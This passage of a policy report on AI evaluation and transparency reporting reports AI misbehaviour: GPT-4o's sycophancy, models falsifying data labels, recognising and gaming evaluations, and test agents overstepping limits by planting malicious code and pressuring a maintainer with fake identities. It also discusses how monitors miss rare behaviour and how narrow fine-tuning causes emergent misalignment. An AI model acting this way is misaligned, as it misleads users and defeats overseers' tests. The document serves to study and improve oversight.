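| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for potentially frontier models; attempts to provoke harmful behaviour | None published in the two accounts |
| A/B test | A small group of users tries the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

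The A/B test could not reveal the problem because it measured approval, which flattery tends to win even when the answer is no better. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating in training, so the test was likely to favour the fault that the training had introduced.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that research part of its launch process. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test of whether the model complied. OpenAI says its reviews of general behaviour were less formal than its reviews of established safety risks, and that personal advice had not been a primary focus.

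OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes how users soon noticed ChatGPT agreeing with them even where they expected pushback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its release notes gave few details, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

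Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

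A simple test asks a model the same question in two separate conversations, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a mistaken opinion or expressed pride in a poor piece of work. Any shift in the model's judgment towards the user's is a measure of sycophancy. The test is easy to repeat, but it mostly measures single replies, while some of the harm in 2025 could build up over a long exchange.

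The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes longer simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user responds to what the model says. OpenAI scores the model by the share of its messages that comply with the company's safety policies. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

These simulations test for some of the most dangerous effects of the 2025 update, such as reinforcing a distressed person's negative emotions. They are less suited to detecting ordinary flattery. A model that praises a hopeless business plan may still comply with every policy on self-harm and emotional reliance, so it could score well without giving honest advice.

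### Why an accurate report could leave it out

The April update came before any of the reporting rules applied, but even today's state laws might not have required a report on it. They require a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and OpenAI thought this change was subtle. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o would have met the laws' computing threshold, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model.

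If a report had been due, OpenAI would have had to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, a category that sycophancy fits badly. A chatbot that encourages many people to act rashly could do a great deal of harm, but the harm would be spread over separate conversations, and the laws cover only mass casualties or very large losses from a single incident. OpenAI could therefore have met the law's requirements, including the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, by truthfully reporting its results on cyberattacks and biological weapons without mentioning sycophancy.

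The same thing can happen with behaviour that the laws do cover, because developers report the results of whatever assessments they chose to make. A fixed list of questions would make omissions easier to see. Charnock and colleagues, for example, would ask developers how their internal models score on tests of persuasion and of awareness of being evaluated. A developer without such a test would have to leave the answer blank or admit that it had none. But someone must first think of the question, and experts on catastrophic risk drawing up a list in early 2025 might easily have left out flattery.

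### What the EU Code adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired, comes closer to covering this case. It lists ten propensities that developers must consider as possible sources of systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent or values, a tendency to manipulate or deceive, hallucination, discriminatory bias, lawlessness, and collusion with other AI systems. The list does not name sycophancy, but it is not exhaustive, and misalignment with human intent could include telling people what they want to hear.

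A developer might still decide that sycophancy is not a systemic risk. Under the Code of Practice, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter people. The Code requires developers to always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but defines it as a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which poorly describes unplanned flattery. But the Code also gives public mental health as an example of what may be at risk, and a model's reach can make a risk systemic. With 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, the argument for treating sycophancy as a systemic risk would have been strong.

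The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of questions to find unexpected behaviour related to a systemic risk. OpenAI had already done something similar in April 2025, when its experts talked to the model and some felt that something was off. The company launched the update despite this vague warning.

Two of the Code's reporting requirements might therefore have been more useful. The developer must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, which could have put the conflict between the testers' judgement and the quantitative results on record. It must also send the AI Office its specification of how the model should behave. An official could compare that document with the list of tests and ask about any principle that no test covered. In April 2025, the comparison would have shown that sycophancy was one of them.

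Developers must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An official who read the transcripts of a mathematics test might notice a fault that the test did not score, such as constant praise for the user, but five samples would be enough only if the fault was common.

### When the behaviour is too rare for the test

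GPT-4o's sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days, but other behaviour is so rare that it may not appear even when a developer runs the right test.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the highest rate compatible with a clean result is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

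A developer that sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.3 percent. The true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3,000 events per million uses. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the probability that it occurs in any one run. Claude Mythos Preview attempted concealment in under 0.001 percent of interactions, so a tester would need at least 300,000 runs to have that chance of seeing an attempt.

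Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran enough trials of GPT-6 Astra to find a rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run GPT-6 Astra 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsified labels, and with 1,000 runs, an 18 percent chance.

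Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and the model never falsified a label. By the rule of three, the rate with those prompts is probably below 0.015 percent, or 150 in a million runs. This limit does not apply to the original prompts, where the observed rate was more than ten times this limit.

The rule of three assumes that testers recognise every event. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its automated monitor flagged no cases at the highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule gives an upper limit of about 55 cases in a million, but only for cases that the monitor would flag. If the monitor misses half of all cases at this level, the upper limit for all of them is twice as high.

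It also assumes that the runs do not affect one another. AI agents can break this assumption by leaving accounts or messages that later agents find, as happened in one of AISI's tests in July 2026. A thousand runs that share an internet connection may then provide much less information than a thousand separate runs.

### When the model recognises the test

Running a test many times cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it as well as about the task. It uses *oversight gaming* when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result misleading.

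Models now often write down such suspicions. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo told OpenAI that, because it had only three days for testing and the model recognised evaluations so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

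OpenAI's own figures are lower, probably because it used real coding tasks. When it replayed them, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, up from 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several models had done the original work, and the rate there was 0.76 percent. OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had mentioned that it might be in a test, and GPT-6 Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement did not depend only on recognising tests.

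But these figures include only suspicions that a model writes down, and Claude Mythos Preview often suspected a test without writing that it did. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Excluding the cases with written suspicion may therefore leave in many where the model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In the first case, the report will understate the danger. In the second, it may overstate the danger, unless the model also mistakes a live system for a test.

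### What the UK's testers found by accident

That last possibility became a practical problem for AISI in July 2026. It was testing whether seven models could solve two simulated hacking challenges, and had allowed them to use the internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions online, directed at real people and organisations.

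In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to people, and one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

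Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so these counts are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going outside the task. However, agents also went outside the task in some runs with correct instructions.

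OpenAI explains that the agents' instructions identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. But AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against other people, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI still does not know to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

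AISI discovered this only after its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system and staff read the agent's records. If AISI had looked only at the test's scores, which showed whether the agents solved the challenges, it could have published accurate capability results without learning that an agent had tried to deceive a stranger. The state laws did not require AISI to publish what happened, because AISI is not a developer.

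### A test built to look for the behaviour

AISI then designed a simulation to look for this behaviour. In it, a model works on a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and it appears to have been given internet access by accident. Other AI models simulate every website and outside system, so the model under test cannot reach anyone.

AISI announced on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than previous OpenAI models in this simulation. It did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so these rates do not describe ordinary customer use.

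It would be wrong to say that OpenAI had concealed or overlooked the problem. It had published AISI's earlier results in the system card on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. The card also contains a test of its own in which the two models came out in the opposite order:

| Test | Conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's test | Very hard hacking problems, with off-limits services planted nearby as a temptation; no cyber safeguards | 0% | 55.4% |
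| AISI's simulation, in OpenAI's system card | Instructions do not mention internet access | 12% (60 of 499) | Not given |
| AISI's simulation, in OpenAI's system card | Instructions rule out internet access more explicitly | 0.4% (2 of 500) | Not given |
| AISI's results of 28 September | Version from before release; cyber filters off | 29.2% | 6.3% |

OpenAI's test, built after the Hugging Face breach, measured whether a model would attack nearby systems to get an answer. AISI's simulation let the model misbehave in a different way, against software projects on what looked like the open internet. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for its own test. It also warned that a result of zero did not show that the model would respect every boundary, and AISI's results support that warning.

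The September announcement mainly added the comparison between models. OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not tell from it that GPT-6 Astra had done worse on this test. The overview at the top of the card describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, a claim that most of OpenAI's own tests support. Transformer contrasted AISI's findings with OpenAI's claim that the model was the world's "most intelligent and aligned".

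An important reason for caution about AISI's figures is that GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much less worrying. But models from other companies had also described their surroundings as simulated before acting against real systems, so AISI could not dismiss the attacks for that reason. AISI was running further experiments when OpenAI published the card.

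The rate also depended on how the instructions were worded. A clearer rule against using the internet reduced it from 12 percent to 0.4 percent, which suggests an easy precaution for anyone who uses these models. One sentence in a test can therefore change the reported rate greatly. A developer could honestly report either figure and leave readers with very different impressions.

### Which sources could fill the gaps

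Open-ended testing by outsiders is the most direct way to find behaviour that the developer has no test for. Outsiders suspect different problems than the developer does. AISI, for example, based its simulation on an incident it had experienced itself. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not have been too rare for testers to find. If even one conversation in twenty had been plainly sycophantic, testers would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in 60 conversations. They would then have had to recognise it as a problem, which is easier when they can compare the model with its previous version.

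Outside testers have less time and access than the developer, though. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing, and AISI warns that its tests covered a narrow range of unwanted behaviour. The Code of Practice would help by requiring developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes access to the versions with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. But a developer need not provide this access for a model it considers at least as safe as an earlier one, and OpenAI might well have judged the April update to be that safe.

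Analysis of real use is better than testing at finding rare behaviour, and the model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Someone who examines a million conversations should find about 100 examples of behaviour that occurs in 0.01 percent of them. An automated system can count the examples and report totals without showing users' messages to staff. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging among its suggested monitoring methods.

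The main weakness is that the developer still decides what to count. A system that searched conversations only for help with weapons would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, but this would not cover a flattering reply in an ordinary chat without tools. The developer also controls the data, so outsiders would need access to the conversations, or to a trusted sample of them, to check its totals.

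OpenAI's replay method could provide some of this evidence before a release. In the coding version, the company keeps an earlier conversation fixed and lets the new model write the last turn. It could do the same with past chats from consenting users and compare how often the old and new versions endorse a bad idea. This would probably have exposed the April update's sycophancy. It would be less likely to detect harm that builds up gradually, because the new model writes only one turn. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

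User reports exposed the update's sycophancy. Such reports cost little, cover uses that no tester would think of, and do not depend on the company's choice of tests. But they are less reliable for sycophancy than for most faults, because the people most influenced by a flattering model may be the least likely to complain. Friends, relatives and journalists may notice the problem first. Kashmir Hill's article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy.

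Users also need somewhere useful to send complaints. California's public portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents, and flattery would almost never qualify. The Code suggests that developers collect feedback from users and watch public forums, but developers would still decide whether the complaints revealed a serious problem. If developers published the date and main effects of every update, users could connect a change in behaviour to a change in the model. None of these measures would work for a model that only employees use. The employees would have to notice and report the behaviour themselves, and they are far fewer than the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

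## Fine-tuned and open-weight derivatives: the case of gpt-oss

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. It gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models whose weights it published in August 2025 for anyone to download, run and alter. Before the release, OpenAI voluntarily tested how dangerous it could make the larger model by retraining it. Most people who alter such a model have no duty to test or report anything.

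### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can train those refusals away. The researchers, all at OpenAI, trained gpt-oss as an attacker might and called this malicious fine-tuning.

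The researchers imagined a skilled adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Extra training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of general ability. The researchers then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

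The training improved the model's performance in biology considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The altered version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The training made little difference in hacking, and no model, including o3, got through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered model did not reach High in either field.

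Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed. They did not fine-tune those other models in the same way, but this does not weaken the conclusion, because doing so would probably have made them look stronger relative to gpt-oss. They acknowledge that when each release is compared with existing models, a series of small capability gains could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

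### Derivatives the test could not foresee

The study shows what one team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. The researchers say their training sets were small and their tools basic, and later modifiers may have more data, better tools or better training methods. The researchers did not test whether gpt-oss could help improve AI systems, because they thought it was far from High capability in that area. They also warn of "unmeasured areas" in which the model might have unintended effects.

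Nobody could test every derivative in advance. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its platform in 2025 and reported that users were increasingly making their own versions. Its later report on open models, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. In the first seven months of 2026, users added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

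OpenAI is not among the three largest sources in that report, so gpt-oss must have fewer derivatives than Google's models. No one seems to have published a total for gpt-oss or run a systematic independent test of the uploaded versions. Raw counts also overstate how much there is to test, because many derivatives are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware and may behave much like the original.

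### How narrow training can change behaviour broadly

OpenAI's worst-case study measured capability, but fine-tuning can also change a model's propensities, sometimes in areas that the training data never mention. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, sometimes including statements that it wanted to kill people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

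For comparison, they trained another copy on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. This suggests that the flaws caused the change, rather than fine-tuning on code in general. The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the insecure model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the original researchers picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is probably a better guide.

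Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so someone checking training data for obvious errors could miss the more harmful examples. The researchers also found that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

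Later work makes the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 code examples each. They ran the training twice per model and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest chat models in the group, became misaligned both times. Three others did once, and the rest, including both versions of gpt-oss, never did.

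But each version of gpt-oss became less truthful in one of its two runs after learning to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models, apparently the same ones, on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. That is less surprising, because a model trained to give reckless medical advice is likely to do badly on questions about human safety.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. In 71 percent of the insecure-code cases, stopping earlier avoided misalignment while the model kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. With medical advice, it never achieved this. Stopping early is useful to a careful company, but it only works if someone tests for misalignment during training.

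*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. Minor features of the training data, such as the length of the answers, changed how easily a model became misaligned or recovered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 open-weight models with 13 training datasets. The researchers found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, and warn that such rates depend on the questions asked, the AI model that grades the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned.

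Given these findings, it is hard to predict how a particular derivative will behave. A report on the original model can be accurate about how often it deceives people or gives harmful advice, but those results apply to the weights the developer tested. They may no longer hold after someone fine-tunes the model on a few thousand more examples, and a reader cannot tell from the report whether they still hold.

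A developer could reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning its own model on a few standard datasets before release and publishing what changed. OpenAI had the expertise to do this for gpt-oss. Miles Wang and Olivia Watkins worked on both its emergent misalignment study, published two months before the release, and its worst-case study. But the worst-case study covered only biology and hacking, so Schreiber and Goldstein supplied the results on truthfulness nine months after the release.

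### Who must report on a derivative

On its face, SB 53 covers derivatives. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". A lightly altered copy of a model above the threshold is therefore probably a frontier model too.

The person who altered it is probably not a frontier developer, though, because that definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^20, less than a millionth of the total. The state requires no transparency report or incident report from the company, even if its version is much more dangerous than the original. New York and Illinois have essentially the same definitions.

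The original developer does not have to publish a report on the derivative either, because someone else deployed it. The developer's main duty comes earlier, when it releases the weights. SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" as deployment, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm that the deployment materially contributes to. A large developer's risk assessment should therefore consider what others could turn the model into, though the developer's own framework determines how thoroughly.

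Even this duty would probably not have applied to gpt-oss, had SB 53 been in force. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If gpt-oss-120b used all of its roughly 120 billion parameters for every token, OpenAI would have needed about 140 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, far more than models of that size normally train on. The model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so reaching the threshold would have taken even more. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but does not require them to.

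### The EU's one-third guideline

In the EU, a person who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this only to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They use computation as an indicator of such a change, and treat the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training.

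Someone who downloads a model may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute was used to train it. In that case, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The modifier has to document only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

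Emergent misalignment takes far less computation than this. Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples. At a generous 1,000 tokens per example, and using the same rule of thumb, the training took about

6 × (6.71 × 10^11) × (5.4 × 10^6) ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 operations.

If the original model had taken 10^25 operations to train, the fine-tuning would have used about 0.0002 percent as many. It would have needed roughly 150,000 times as many operations as it used to reach a third of the original total.

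The Commission justifies the guideline by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk. But the experiments show that tiny modifications can also have unforeseen effects. Computing power better indicates how much capability a modifier could add than how the model's behaviour might change.

A limit low enough to include the insecure-code experiment would also include most ordinary fine-tuning, such as a hospital teaching a model its terminology, and the paperwork would rarely reveal anything important. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which the Commission presents as a way to protect innovation. The guidelines are not legally binding and the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could perhaps make an exception for a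 small modification that greatly increased systemic risk, but it would first have to find out that the modification existed.

Fine-tuning on a developer's own servers is easier to supervise. To specialise a closed model such as GPT-4o, a customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The developer can screen the examples, test the new version, monitor the customer's use of it, and switch it off. The Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, which suggests that the developer could remain responsible.

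It is less clear whether California would require a new transparency report for a customer's version. A public report on every such version would be impractical. It would be more useful for the developer to report regularly how many versions it tested and how many became less safe than the original.

The developer has none of these powers over downloaded weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that after an open release, the developer can never withdraw the model or control who uses it. People can remove the model's safeguards and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

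### Original developers outside the rules

The reporting rules may not apply to the original developer of an open-weight model either. A company with revenue of $500 million or less is exempt from most of the state laws' duties, however much computing power it uses. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a basic transparency report but not a risk assessment. A company with higher revenue doesn't have to publish even the basic report for a model trained below that threshold, as gpt-oss probably was.

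Several leading open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies. SB 53's definitions do not exclude foreign developers, but California could struggle to investigate or fine a company with no staff or assets in the United States. New York's law requires a link to the state, and it is unclear whether a free download there is enough.

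The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Commission's guidelines say that uploading weights to a public download site can count as doing so. If the model poses no systemic risk and has a free and open-source licence, the provider need not write technical documentation for the authorities or appoint an EU representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider whose model poses systemic risk has the full set of duties even if the licence is free and open-source, although enforcing them against a company outside the EU may be difficult.

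AISI's tests show how soon capabilities at the closed frontier can appear in models from such companies. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated attack from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview:

| Open-weight model | Short cyber tasks | The Last Ones | Estimated cost of one full attempt at The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
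| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests that this model lags further behind on long attacks, though AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so someone skilled at modifying them might get somewhat better results.

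At that pace, a capability that first appears in a model covered by the state laws could be available in an uncovered one after one or two quarterly filings. The gap may sometimes be longer. If it had stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict this, because the gains in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large.

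AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

### Testing what people download

Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, which makes such tests a good substitute for missing reports. They can also retest exactly the same weights years later, because the developer cannot change a copy already downloaded. The tests can be cheap. At AISI's prices, ten full attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, excluding staff and the cost of building the simulation. The main weakness of these tests is timing, since a government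 that first gets the weights on release day cannot prevent their spread.

The number of derivatives is a harder problem. Running those ten attempts on each of about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would cost a government about $92,000 a day at the GLM-5.2 price. Many derivatives are smaller and would cost less to test, but most would be of little interest.

Sampling is more practical. Hugging Face publishes data on how often each model is downloaded and which original it came from. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses this data to track the popularity of open models. A government institute or university could test the most downloaded derivatives of each major model and a random sample of the rest. If 300 randomly chosen derivatives all passed a test, probably fewer than 1 percent of the derivatives listed on Hugging Face would fail it.

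The testers should ask the original and the derivative the same questions to see what the modification changed. Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark for this purpose, and it tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. With only a single score, testers could miss that a derivative had become more deceptive but less violent.

Sampling would miss versions that people never upload, which probably include those of most criminals and many companies. Download counts also measure use imperfectly, because one company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. A popular derivative may also be unsafe by design. Some people want a model that refuses nothing, so testers would need to distinguish intended changes from unexpected ones.

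Companies that host models could report things outsiders cannot see, such as which derivatives are suddenly becoming popular, what users have complained about, and which uploads they have removed. The state laws place their duties on developers, and the EU guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as its provider. A short yearly summary of removals and complaints would be a modest request, though a large site could not be expected to test 2 million models.

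Cloud companies are well placed to notice very large training runs, and they could tell a regulator when a customer appears to have passed the EU's one-third mark. But they are unlikely to notice the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. The DeepSeek-V3.1 example would take the equivalent of about 15 hours on one modern AI chip, assuming 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and would look like thousands of other small jobs. To identify it, the company would have to inspect its customers' data, which many customers would reasonably refuse to allow.

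The original developer can also help. The EU Code's monitoring methods, as listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include watching code repositories and social media, running bug bounties and supporting outside research. A signatory that released an open-weight model with systemic risk could use these methods to follow its best-known derivatives and update its Model Report if it learned something new, but it could not correct the derivatives themselves.

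### Whether open weights make scrutiny easier

Supporters of open-weight models can fairly argue that outsiders have a better chance of finding problems in them than in closed ones. Apollo Research needed an invitation to test GPT-6 Astra and had to finish within a few days. Researchers studying an open model face neither limit, and they can repeat one another's experiments on identical weights. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model at several points during fine-tuning and found when the misalignment began. They could not do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give them the intermediate checkpoints.

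Access to a model's internal workings may reveal problems that questioning it misses. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was present in every emergently misaligned model they examined. They associate it with toxic characters in the training text, and it sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests showed any. They could look for it because they worked at OpenAI. Any researcher with the skill and hardware can try the same method on an open-weight model. AISI says some of its safety research depends on access to model weights.

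EU law partly relies on this argument. It treats publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information as a form of transparency, which is one reason it exempts some open-source providers from documentation requirements. But weights reveal little about how a developer made a model. The European Open Source AI Index records that the licence for gpt-oss covers only the weights. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that an open release does not necessarily disclose much about the training data, which is why providers must still publish a summary of it.

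Public access also does not guarantee that anyone will examine a model. Researchers tend to study well-known original models and derivatives they have made themselves, while a small company's version may have thousands of users without any outsider having tested it. Even a researcher who does examine that version can't see how people use it, because any records of use are on other people's computers.

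## What outside examiners can see: the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

When a company runs a model only on its own servers, outsiders need its permission to read the records of what the model did. OpenAI gave three researchers that permission after the Hugging Face breach. Their report of 26 August 2026 explains why hundreds of AI agents joined the attack and how they organised it, which OpenAI's first account did not. But the researchers had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

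### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back for two more, starting on 5 August and 15 August.

The extra visits changed what the investigators could conclude. They relied mainly on transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning step by step, and on messages from the board the agents had used to communicate. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find which agents had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and they could identify the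 agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

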